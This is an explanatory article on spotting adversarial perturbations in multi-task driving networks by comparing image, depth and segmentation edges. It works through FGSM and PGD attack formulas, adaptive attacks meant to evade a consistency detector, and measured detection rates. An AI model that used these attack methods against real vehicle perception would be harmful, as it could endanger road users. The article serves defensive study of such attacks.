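# Detecting adversarial perturbations by checking depth against segmentation in multi-task driving networks

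## Multi-task driving networks, adversarial perturbations and how a detector is scored

A multi-task driving network is a neural network that predicts several properties of a road scene from one camera image, such as how far away each point is (depth), what kind of thing it belongs to (segmentation) and which way the surface there faces. These predictions describe the same scene, so they should be consistent. For instance, where the predicted class changes from a car to the building behind it, the predicted distance should jump as well. Some researchers propose using this consistency to detect adversarial perturbations, which are changes an attacker makes to an image that a person can't see but that cause the network to misread it. If the perturbation distorts one prediction more than another, the predictions contradict each other, and a program that compares them can raise an alarm. Klingner,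 Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, built such a detector for depth and segmentation. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built one for object boxes and object masks.

### One image, several predictions

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. In a multi-task network, these numbers pass through a shared encoder, a stack of layers that turns them into features, which are coarser grids of numbers that respond to contours, textures and parts of objects. Each task has its own decoder, which makes a prediction from these shared features. If F is the encoder and D is one task's decoder, that task's prediction for image x is D(F(x)).

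The decoders produce different outputs for each pixel. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or person. In the network of Klingner and colleagues, the segmentation decoder gives a probability for every class, and the pixel is assigned the most probable one. Their depth decoder gives a single distance, and the distances for all pixels form the depth map. A decoder for surface normals gives three numbers that together describe a direction. On a flat road the normals point straight up, and on the back of a van they point towards the camera behind it. During training, each task has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its prediction is, and the training procedure adjusts the whole network to lower a weighted sum of these losses. The encoder is therefore adjusted to reduce the losses of all the tasks, and each decoder to reduce only the loss of its own task.

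Networks are built this way mainly to save computing resources, since a car must run many perception tasks at once, in real time, on its onboard computer. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that finds objects, drivable road and lane lines with 4.43 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Three separate networks for the same jobs need 9.68 million, and the joint network performed better overall. What the encoder learns from one task can also help with another, but tasks with little in common may pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions and make the predictions worse, which researchers call negative transfer.

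Wang and colleagues describe a fully shared encoder as the most common design in multi-task learning, and recent driving networks use it. *AurigaNet* (2026) has one encoder and three decoders, for drivable areas, traffic objects and lanes. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses shared features from several cameras to predict depth, three-dimensional object boxes and occupancy (which small cells of space contain something). It treats the three outputs as descriptions of the same scene, which is close to the premise of a consistency check.

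Carmakers publish less about their designs. According to Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page, the company's per-camera networks perform semantic segmentation, object detection and depth estimation. But in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI software, describes a single network that the company trains as a whole, from sensor input to driving controls. A consistency check could work in such a system only if the network still produced depth, classes or boxes as intermediate outputs. Wang and colleagues consider pipelines with a separate perception stage the dominant design, and those pipelines already produce these outputs.

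### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to make a network's predictions wrong. Random noise of the same size usually does far less damage. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n input values and the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, changes the sum by ε·m·n. This change grows with the number of values even though ε stays the same, and a colour image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has more than six million values. With random noise, the shifts mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for this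 reasoning to apply to them.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), carries this over to a real network in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y the correct output and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that makes the prediction worse. In the best-known demonstration of FGSM, changing pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record was enough to change the class that an image classifier assigned to a photograph.

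A single step relies on the gradient at the clean image, and the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from the clean image by more than ε back within that limit. With ε = 8, a pixel whose clean value is 100 must stay between 92 and 108. PGD commonly starts from a random point within these limits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so the conjecture is less certain for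 networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

Papers define ε differently. In the formulas above, it is the most that any one pixel value may change. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition, with values from 1 to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and Chen and colleagues set ε to 16. Klingner and colleagues instead define it as the root mean square of the change over all pixel values. For FGSM the two definitions give nearly the same number, because every value moves by the same amount. They differ when a perturbation is concentrated in one place. If an attacker shifts one per cent of the values by 40 and leaves the rest alone, the maximum change is 40 but the root mean square is 4.

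### What the attacker aims at and what the attacker knows

An attacker on a multi-task network must choose which losses to raise. A single-task attack raises the loss of one task and ignores the others. A joint attack raises the losses of two or more tasks together, usually by replacing L in the formulas above with their sum. Mao and colleagues point out that a single-task attack does more damage to its target, since the perturbation need not serve any other purpose. They also consider it realistic, because an attacker who corrupts the reading of a traffic light may cause an accident even if every other prediction is right. A single-task attack may leave the other outputs intact for a consistency check to compare against the target's output. A joint attack corrupts those outputs too, though not necessarily in a way that makes them consistent with each other.

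The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the aim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls attacks with partial knowledge gray-box. FGSM and PGD need gradients and hence white-box access, but an attacker without that access can compute the perturbation on a different network, and it often transfers to the target.

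An attacker may know about the detector as well as the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, knowing how it works. Against a consistency check, the attacker would look for a perturbation that makes the predictions wrong but keeps them in agreement with each other. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case, but many papers use "white-box" for an attacker who knows only the network. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has the architecture and weights of the model under attack and makes no attempt to satisfy the detector. Results against such an attacker are useful, but they do not show how well the check would work once it is public. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attackers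 and failed against stronger ones, and asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks.

### Withstanding an attack and noticing one

Defences have two different aims. One is robustness, which means that the network's predictions stay right when the image is changed. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a digit classifier that was right on more than 89% of images under their strongest attacks, but the figure for small colour photographs was only 46%. Mao and colleagues also study robustness, asking whether training on several tasks makes a network harder to fool.

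The other aim is detection. A detector leaves the predictions as they are and reports when something is wrong with them. Klingner and colleagues envisage that the planning software can then treat the network's output as unreliable. The car still needs a safe way to carry on without that output, but a detector can often be added to a finished network, and a consistency check needs no attacked images for training.

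To defeat a defence that includes a detector, a perturbation must both change the output and evade the detector, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) explains. Many evaluations of detectors nevertheless use attackers who do not know the detector is there. If a perturbation is so weak that the predictions hardly change, they will still agree with each other and a consistency check will not flag it, but this miss does little harm. Misses are dangerous when the predictions are badly wrong, so a detector's results are most informative alongside a measure of the damage the attack did.

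### Scoring a detector

A consistency check typically gives each image a score for how well the predictions fit together, and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Suppose that five clean images score 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.52, and that five attacked images score 0.78, 0.61, 0.45, 0.33 and 0.20. The attacked images tend to score lower, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that do. Both depend on the threshold:

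| Alarm if the score is below | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 100% |

A detection rate therefore means little without a false positive rate, since a detector that flags every image reaches 100%. Klingner and colleagues use clean images to fix the false positive rate at 5%, then report the detection rate. They prefer this to summary scores because it is easier to interpret and allows different detectors to be compared fairly. Even 5% is high for a moving car. At 30 images per second, it would produce one or two false alarms every second, so a practical system would presumably have to wait for several suspicious images in a row before acting.

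The alternative is to consider all thresholds together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies across its range, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, there are 25 ways to pair an attacked image with a clean one, and the attacked image has the lower score in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1. The AUC figures that Chen and colleagues report are not directly comparable with those of Klingner and colleagues, because the area also counts thresholds with far more false alarms than drivers would tolerate. Two detectors with the same AUC can have quite different detection rates at a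 false positive rate of 5%.

### Datasets and accuracy measures

Most experiments in this field use a few public image collections. Cityscapes contains urban driving scenes and is a standard test for semantic segmentation; Klingner and colleagues train on 2,975 of its images and validate on 500. KITTI, also a driving dataset, is the usual benchmark for depth, and the same group trains on 29,000 of its images and validates on 200. BDD100K is a large and varied driving collection, from which Chen and colleagues use 1,000 images that have both object boxes and object masks. NYUv2 and Taskonomy contain indoor scenes. The NYUv2 images were recorded with a depth camera, while Taskonomy has labels for many tasks on each image. Mao and colleagues use up to eleven of these tasks, including depth and surface normals. Results from indoor scenes may not fully carry over to roads, because distances in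 a room are short and flat walls fill much of the picture.

Researchers measure how far an attack degrades segmentation using the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labelling assign to the class by the number that at least one of them does, then average over the classes. If 80 pixels are truly road, the network marks 90 as road and 70 are in both sets, the value for road is 70 out of 100, or 0.7. For object detection and instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, they use mean average precision (mAP). A predicted object counts as correct if its class is right and its box or mask overlaps the true one sufficiently. Average precision summarises, for one class, the share of predicted objects that are correct as the network goes from reporting only its most confident predictions to reporting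 nearly all of them, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

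## How the edge-consistency detector compares image, depth and segmentation

The detector by Klingner and colleagues compares edges, the places where something changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. A camera image has edges where the colour changes, a depth map where the distance jumps, and a segmentation where the class changes. On a clean image, many of these edges coincide. The detector extracts an edge map from each of the three sources, scores the similarity of each pair of maps, and raises an alarm if at least two of the three scores are unusually low.

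### The network and its training

Klingner and colleagues reused the network design of SGDepth, which Klingner, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*. Its shared encoder is a ResNet-18, a common image network with one convolutional layer followed by four blocks of four convolutional layers each. A convolutional layer calculates each output value from a small patch of its input, using the same weights at every position.

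The encoder's features are coarser than the image, so the two decoders enlarge them. Both decoders have the same design, with ten convolutional layers. After every two layers, a decoder also takes in encoder features of matching resolution through a skip connection. These connections bring fine detail back into the output, including the outlines that the detector compares.

For each pixel, the depth decoder outputs a number v between 0 and 1, which the network converts to a distance d = 1/(a·v + b). The constants a and b keep the distance between 0.1 and 100.

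The network learns segmentation and depth from different images. Each batch contains six Cityscapes images with class labels and six KITTI images without measured distances. The KITTI images come from videos, so training can use the predicted depth and an estimate of the camera's motion to reconstruct a frame from the frames just before and after it. If a predicted distance is wrong, the reconstruction takes colours from the wrong place, and its mismatch with the real frame counts towards the depth loss. In the shared encoder, adjustments for depth are weighted 0.9 and those for segmentation 0.1.

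Learning from video in this way does not determine the overall scale of the scene. If everything were twice as large and the camera moved twice as far, the video would look the same.

### Three edge maps

Each edge map holds two numbers per pixel, one for the change to the next pixel in the row and one for the change to the next pixel in the column. In the image, the edge value is the average change over the three colour channels, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

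e_image = (|ΔR| + |ΔG| + |ΔB|) / 3

If one pixel has the colour (200, 100, 60) and its neighbour (170, 100, 90), the channels change by 30, 0 and 30. The average change is 20, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the segmentation, the edge value is 1 if two neighbouring pixels have different classes and 0 if they have the same class. The size of the difference between class numbers has no meaning because the numbers are arbitrary. The edge map shows where the class changes but not what the classes are, so it would stay the same if an attack changed every pixel of a car to "truck".

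For depth, the detector first takes the inverse of every distance and divides it by the average inverse over the whole image. The edge value is the change in this normalised quantity:

e_depth = |Δρ|, where ρ = (1/d) / mean(1/d)

Inverse depth gives more weight to objects close to the car. A jump from 10 to 30 metres changes 1/d by 0.067, while an equal jump from 60 to 80 metres changes it by only 0.004. Zhu, Brazil and Liu made a similar choice for the same reason in *The Edge of Depth* (2020), where they used segmentation to sharpen depth maps. Dividing by the average removes the unknown scale of the scene. It also creates a blind spot, because an attack that doubled every distance, a serious error for a car that must decide when to brake, would leave the depth edges unchanged.

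### Structural similarity

To compare two edge maps, the detector uses structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that engineers mostly use to judge how much compression or noise has degraded a picture. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, set it out as a product of three terms, calculated in a small window around each pixel:

SSIM = l · c · s

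l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two maps in the window, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be high in the same places. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a window is almost blank.

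For ordinary pictures, l compares brightness and c compares contrast. For edge maps, l compares the amount of edge in the window, and c compares how much the edge values vary. Each term equals 1 when the two maps match in that respect and gets smaller as they diverge. The structure term s is essentially a correlation coefficient that depends on whether the edges are in the same places. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that s, and therefore the whole score, can be negative because the covariance can be negative. The score for a pair of maps is the average over all windows. The standard version uses windows of 11 by 11 pixels and gives the most weight to pixels near the centre.

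A row of six pixels is enough to show how this works. Suppose that pixels 1 to 3 show a car 10 metres away and pixels 4 to 6 show a building 30 metres away. The inverse depths are 0.1 and 0.033, with an average of 0.067, so the normalised values are 1.5 on the car and 0.5 on the building. The only change is a drop of 1 after pixel 3, which gives the depth edge map

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

The class changes from car to building at the same point, so the segmentation edge map is identical. All three SSIM terms are 1, so SSIM is 1.

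Now suppose that an attack moves the segmentation edge to pixel 5:

0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

Each map still has an average of 1/6 and a variance of 5/36, so l and c remain 1. The covariance is the average of the pixel-by-pixel products minus the product of the averages. No pixel has an edge in both maps, so the average product is 0 and the covariance is −1/36. Ignoring the small constants, s is (−1/36)/(5/36) = −0.2, so SSIM falls from 1 to −0.2.

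Predicted depth seldom jumps as cleanly as this. If the network spreads the same drop over three steps, the depth edge map becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, and the scores change:

| Position of the segmentation edge | SSIM with a sharp depth edge | SSIM with a blurred depth edge |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 3 (correct) | 1 | 0.64 |
| Pixel 4 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| Pixel 5 | −0.2 | −0.32 |

When the depth edge is sharp, a one-pixel error lowers the SSIM score as much as a two-pixel error. Blur makes the score fall more gradually, but then even a correct segmentation scores only 0.64. Zhu and colleagues instead measure the distance from each pixel on a segmentation edge to the nearest depth edge, leaving out pairs that are 20 or more pixels apart. Their measure reflects how far an edge has moved, whereas SSIM mainly reflects whether the edges still overlap.

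Klingner and colleagues also tried simpler comparisons. They replaced SSIM with the average absolute difference between the maps, and in another version they reduced the image and depth edges to ones and zeros. Both versions detected fewer attacks on average.

### Windows with no class boundary

Most windows in a street scene lie inside a road, a wall or the sky and contain no class boundary. The segmentation edge map is zero throughout such a window, and the formula reduces to

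SSIM = C₁/(μ² + C₁) · C₂/(σ² + C₂)

where μ and σ belong to the other map. If the other map is blank as well, the score is 1. If it isn't, the constants determine how quickly the score drops. Their usual values are C₁ = (0.01·L)² and C₂ = (0.03·L)², where L is the range of possible values. With L = 1, an average colour change of 0.02 between neighbouring pixels, about five steps on the 0–255 scale, already limits the score to 0.2. Rough asphalt, leaves or camera noise can easily cause changes of that size. This probably explains much of why segmentation and image agree so poorly even on clean images.

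A perturbation can also lower the score without changing any prediction. An FGSM attack with ε = 8 moves many neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which can change the difference between them by 16 steps. This adds faint edges all over the image, including places where neither the depth map nor the segmentation has any. The detector therefore responds partly to the attack's damage to the predictions and partly to the noise in the image.

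Depth maps have a similar background. For a level camera above a flat road, inverse depth shrinks by the same amount with each row towards the horizon. The depth edge map therefore has a small constant value over the whole road, while the segmentation edge map is zero there.

### From three scores to one alarm

The detector calculates three scores for each image: segmentation–image, image–depth and segmentation–depth. Each score has its own threshold, set so that a given share of the clean validation images falls below it. For KITTI, a share of 5% is ten images.

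The detector raises an alarm only when at least two scores are below their thresholds. For example, with thresholds of 0.17 for segmentation–image, 0.30 for image–depth and 0.38 for segmentation–depth, an image that scores 0.15, 0.33 and 0.20 raises an alarm, because segmentation disagrees with both the image and the depth map. If the third score were 0.41, there would be no alarm, because only the first score would be below its threshold.

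The vote reduces false alarms. If each score fell below its threshold on 5% of clean images, independently of the others, two or more would do so on only 0.7% of images. If all three always fell below their thresholds on the same images, the figure would be 5%. The real scores are unlikely to be independent, since any two share a source.

The paper describes the vote as redundant because the alarm still goes off if one of the three scores doesn't register the attack. But this redundancy depends on the attack. If a perturbation corrupts only the segmentation, it lowers the segmentation–image and segmentation–depth scores, but the image and depth map may still agree. Both affected scores then have to fall below their thresholds to trigger the alarm. The detector can still work when one score fails to register the attack only if the perturbation also corrupts the depth map or adds enough noise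 to the image to lower the image–depth score.

The network and detector together process 20 images per second on an NVIDIA Tesla P100 graphics card, and comparing the maps takes very little of the processing time.

### Training the network to agree with itself

A score can only fall noticeably if it starts reasonably high. Klingner and colleagues therefore added a third loss to the usual losses for segmentation and depth:

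J_total = J_seg + J_depth + w · J_edge

The edge-consistency loss J_edge is 1 minus the SSIM averaged over the three pairs of maps, the two directions and all pixels. SSIM is calculated in windows of 3 by 3 pixels. The loss decreases as the edges agree better. It needs no labels, because it compares only the image and the network's own outputs. Klingner and colleagues chose the weight w = 0.003 using the KITTI validation set.

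For this loss, they can't use the segmentation edges described above. Training relies on gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the network's weights. Suppose that a pixel is "building" with a probability of 0.80 and "car" with a probability of 0.20. A tiny change in the weights might move these figures to 0.79 and 0.21, but the final class is still "building" and the edge map is exactly the same. The gradient is zero, so the training procedure gets no indication of which way to adjust the network. The loss therefore takes edges from the class probabilities:

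e_prob = (|Δp₁| + |Δp₂| + … + |Δp_S|) / S

where S is the number of classes and Δp is the change in one class's probability from a pixel to its neighbour. This value responds to every small adjustment.

The network's weights are fixed during detection, so the detector can use the final classes. An attacker then has no useful gradient for the detector's scores, but the version that uses class probabilities is an obvious substitute for the attacker to use.

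Klingner and colleagues compared several ways of training the network on the KITTI validation images. In the table, "depth accuracy" is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The last three columns show average SSIM scores on clean images.

| Training | mIoU (%) | Depth accuracy | Segmentation–image | Image–depth | Segmentation–depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
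| No edge loss | 50.1 | 0.894 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Edge loss on segmentation–image only | 48.8 | 0.894 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Edge loss on image–depth only | 51.1 | 0.885 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Edge loss on segmentation–depth only | 48.5 | 0.891 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Edge loss on all three pairs | 51.6 | 0.894 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The full edge loss raised the mIoU from 50.1 to 51.6 and left depth accuracy unchanged. The gain may be partly due to chance, since similar networks in the same comparison scored from 47.4 to 51.6. Training on both tasks mattered more. A network trained only for segmentation reached an mIoU of 45.2, and one trained only for depth had an accuracy of 0.878.

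The full loss raised the clean scores only slightly, from 0.20, 0.34 and 0.41 to 0.21, 0.36 and 0.44. The original SGDepth, which leaves moving objects out of the depth loss, also reaches 0.44 for segmentation–depth without the full loss. Even so, Klingner and colleagues found that the edge loss improved average detection rates.

For the versions trained on only one pair, they used a weight of 0.01, about three times as large. Strengthening the agreement of one pair can weaken that of another. When the loss covered only image and depth, their agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.52, but segmentation–depth agreement fell from 0.41 to 0.24 and depth accuracy also dropped. This is probably because the network learned to put depth edges wherever the image had an edge, including at shadows and textures, where the class doesn't change. Klingner and colleagues report that the effect grew with the loss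 weight and appeared in all their experiments of this kind.

The segmentation–image score barely changed, even when the loss covered only that pair. The network can't change the image, and training on class labels discourages it from drawing a boundary around every patch of texture. The loss can also change the class probabilities without changing the final classes, which the detector uses to compute this score.

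### Why clean images don't agree perfectly

Even after this training, the clean scores are far below 1, partly because image, depth and segmentation edges have different causes. *RINDNet* (Pu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the edges in an image into four types, caused by a change in colour or texture, a change in lighting, a change in the direction a surface faces, or a jump in depth. Only a jump in depth reliably gives a sharp edge in the depth map. Class boundaries also depend on how people define the classes.

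| Place in the scene | Edge in the image | Edge in the depth map | Edge in the segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in front of a building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow on the road | Yes | No | No |
| Lane marking | Yes | No | No |
| Foot of a kerb | Usually | No | Yes |
| Wall meeting the ground | Usually | No | Yes |
| Parked car in front of another car | Usually | Yes | No |
| Street seen through a car window | Yes | Yes | No |
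| Dark car against a dark wall | Weak | Yes | Yes |

The table applies when the depth and segmentation predictions are both correct. Shadows and lane markings change the colour of the road but not its shape. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) includes painted markings in the "road" class, so a correct segmentation has no edge at them. Brickwork and posters also create image edges that correct depth and segmentation predictions lack. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that their edge loss may not be ideal for accuracy, because it encourages depth and segmentation edges at shadows and textures, where neither belongs.

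At a kerb, the segmentation has an edge but the depth does not. Cordts and colleagues count the kerb as part of the sidewalk, so the class changes where the kerb's face meets the road, but the surface is continuous there and the distance doesn't jump. The same happens at the foot of a wall, where Pu and colleagues note that depth changes direction without a break. *Fast Graph-Based Object Segmentation for RGB-D Images* (2016) reports that most of an object's outline has a depth jump, except where the object touches the surface it rests on. One example is where a car's tyres meet the road. *Depth Extraction from Videos Using Geometric Context and Occlusion Boundaries* (2015) likewise treats depth as smooth across surface markings and changes of orientation, with jumps only where one thing hides part of another.

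Elsewhere, the segmentation lacks an edge that the depth map should have. Semantic segmentation doesn't separate objects of the same class, so a row of parked cars can merge into one region even though each car is at a different distance. *SemARFlow* (2023), which estimates motion in driving scenes, had this problem when it replaced image edges with class boundaries, so it went back to image edges for vehicles and people and kept class boundaries for everything else. Labelling rules also leave out edges. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* explains that labelled objects never have holes, so whatever is visible through a car's windows counts as car, and a house behind the leaves of a tree counts as tree.

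These natural mismatches can produce the same pattern of scores as an attack that corrupts one task's output, in which two scores fall and the third does not. Suppose a shadow adds an edge at pixel 5 of the six-pixel row, so that the image edge map is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 while depth and segmentation both keep their one edge at pixel 3. The segmentation–image and image–depth scores each drop to 0.49, and segmentation–depth stays at 1. Kerbs lower the two scores that involve depth, and merged cars lower the two that involve segmentation. The thresholds allow for the usual amount of mismatch in the validation images. A street with unusually hard shadows, or a city with different paving, could have more mismatch and cause extra false alarms until someone resets the thresholds.

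Errors by the network add to the disagreement, and they are largest near object boundaries, where the detector most needs accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested an existing depth network on KITTI and found that 91% of its predicted distances away from object boundaries were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, compared with 70% of those within three pixels of a boundary.

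## What the edge-consistency detector caught, and what it missed

Klingner and colleagues tested their detector on 200 validation images from KITTI and 500 from Cityscapes. They perturbed every image at six strengths, from ε = 1 to ε = 32, and counted how many the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 5%. They had designed the detector using the KITTI images and did not change it for Cityscapes.

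The main comparison covers four attacks and two kinds of random noise. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and Orthogonal-PGD. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps starting from the clean image, and Orthogonal-PGD is a version of PGD designed to evade detectors. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every pixel value, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a few pixels black or white.

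### Detection rates by attack and strength

The table gives the percentage of perturbed images that raised an alarm.

| Dataset | Perturbation | ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | FGSM | 6 | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | BIM | 6 | 7 | 28 | 74 | 98 | 99 |
| KITTI | PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
| KITTI | Orthogonal-PGD | 6 | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 | 100 |
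| KITTI | Gaussian noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | Salt-and-pepper noise | 5 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 99 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | FGSM | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | BIM | 10 | 38 | 86 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Cityscapes | Orthogonal-PGD | 11 | 37 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Gaussian noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
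| Cityscapes | Salt-and-pepper noise | 4 | 4 | 11 | 65 | 100 | 100 |

The detector catches nearly all strong perturbations, flagging at least 96% of images in every row at ε = 16. At ε = 1, it flags only slightly more perturbed images than clean ones, but this matters little if such a weak perturbation leaves the predictions mostly right.

The dangerous misses occur at intermediate attack strengths. On KITTI, the detector flags 5% of PGD-attacked images at ε = 2, 31% at ε = 4 and 71% at ε = 8. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD at ε = 4 can fool the network to a large degree without detection. The detector misses more than two-thirds of the KITTI images attacked at this strength, although they call this an edge case.

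They also state that the detector reliably catches all perturbations from ε = 8 upwards. This is true for the four attacks on Cityscapes, where the detection rates at ε = 8 are 99% or 100%. But in their KITTI results at ε = 8, the detector misses 29% of the images attacked with PGD (58 out of 200) and 38% of those attacked with Orthogonal-PGD. With 200 images, chance could shift a rate near 70% by about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the difference.

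Klingner and colleagues use this statement to propose that robust training protect the network against weak perturbations and the detector deal with strong ones, with the switch somewhere between ε = 4 and ε = 8. The KITTI results put the switch closer to ε = 16, so the network would have to withstand perturbations two to four times as strong before the detector could be relied on.

The detector works better on Cityscapes at nearly every attack strength. The network learned segmentation from Cityscapes images, so its class boundaries are probably cleaner there. The spread of the clean scores also matters, because if edge agreement varies widely among a dataset's clean images, the threshold must be low to keep false alarms at 5%. An attack can then reduce agreement further before the detector flags it.

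### Whose false positive rate is 5%?

Klingner and colleagues define each of the detector's three thresholds by the share of clean scores below it, then say that the thresholds fix the false positive rate at 5%. They do not say whether this is the rate for each check or for the vote that combines them.

If each check flags 5% of clean images, the vote's false positive rate depends on how often the checks fail together. It would be 0.7% if the checks were independent, and it could be at most 7.5%, which would require every failing image to fail exactly two checks. On KITTI it is probably close to 5%, because the rates at ε = 1 are all 5% or 6%, and images changed that little should raise an alarm about as often as clean ones.

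Klingner and colleagues set the 5% false-alarm rate themselves by choosing thresholds on clean validation images. They then attacked images from the same validation set, so the experiments do not show how many false alarms the detector would raise on clean images not used to set the thresholds.

### Which design choices helped

To test the design, Klingner and colleagues repeated the FGSM attack with one component changed at a time. They tried a network trained without the edge-consistency loss and the two simpler edge comparisons (absolute differences and binary edges). For the binary edges, they set the strongest 5% of image and depth edge values to 1 and the rest to 0. The averages in the table cover all six attack strengths.

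| Version | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | KITTI, average | Cityscapes, ε = 2 | Cityscapes, ε = 4 | Cityscapes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 42 | 97 | 59 | 43 | 100 | 75 |
| No edge loss in training | 35 | 70 | 53 | 27 | 82 | 70 |
| Absolute difference instead of SSIM | 15 | 58 | 48 | 11 | 45 | 60 |
| Binary edges | 12 | 38 | 44 | 8 | 27 | 54 |

The averages understate the differences between versions of the detector, because all versions catch nearly all attacks at ε = 16 and ε = 32 and almost none at ε = 1. The edge loss raises the KITTI average by only six points, but at ε = 8 it raises the detection rate from 70% to 97%. The choice of SSIM matters more than the loss at most of the intermediate strengths.

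Klingner and colleagues attribute the benefit of the edge loss to better agreement on clean images. That may be right, although the average clean scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.03. They tuned the weight of the loss on the KITTI validation images, so the KITTI gain could partly come from that tuning. The gain on Cityscapes is better evidence that the loss helps.

All of these comparisons use FGSM, a one-step attack that the full detector catches much more easily than PGD at ε = 8 on KITTI. The versions could rank differently against stronger attacks.

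### Image noise or contradictory predictions?

The detector is meant to work because an attack makes the predictions contradict the image and each other. Gaussian noise is a useful control because it has no target and usually damages predictions less than an attack of the same strength. If the detector responded mainly to damaged predictions, it should flag Gaussian noise less often than attacks.

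The detector often flags random noise at least about as often as it flags adversarial perturbations. On KITTI at ε = 4, it flags 49% of images with Gaussian noise, compared with 42% for FGSM and 31% for PGD. At ε = 8, the figures are 96%, 97% and 71%. On Cityscapes, the Gaussian rates also match or exceed those of nearly every attack. Klingner and colleagues include random noise to give a fuller picture of the detector, but these results raise the possibility that it mainly detects noise.

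Noise adds faint edges to the image, and two of the three checks use the image, so their scores can fall even if no prediction changes. Consider a patch of clear sky with no variation in colour and no class boundary, where the segmentation–image score starts at 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε makes neighbouring pixel values differ by about 1.13·ε on average. With the usual SSIM constants, this puts a ceiling on the patch's score, even if the network still labels every pixel correctly:

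| Noise strength ε | Average new image edge, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Highest possible score for the patch | Gaussian detection rate on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.84 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.56 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.24 | 49% |
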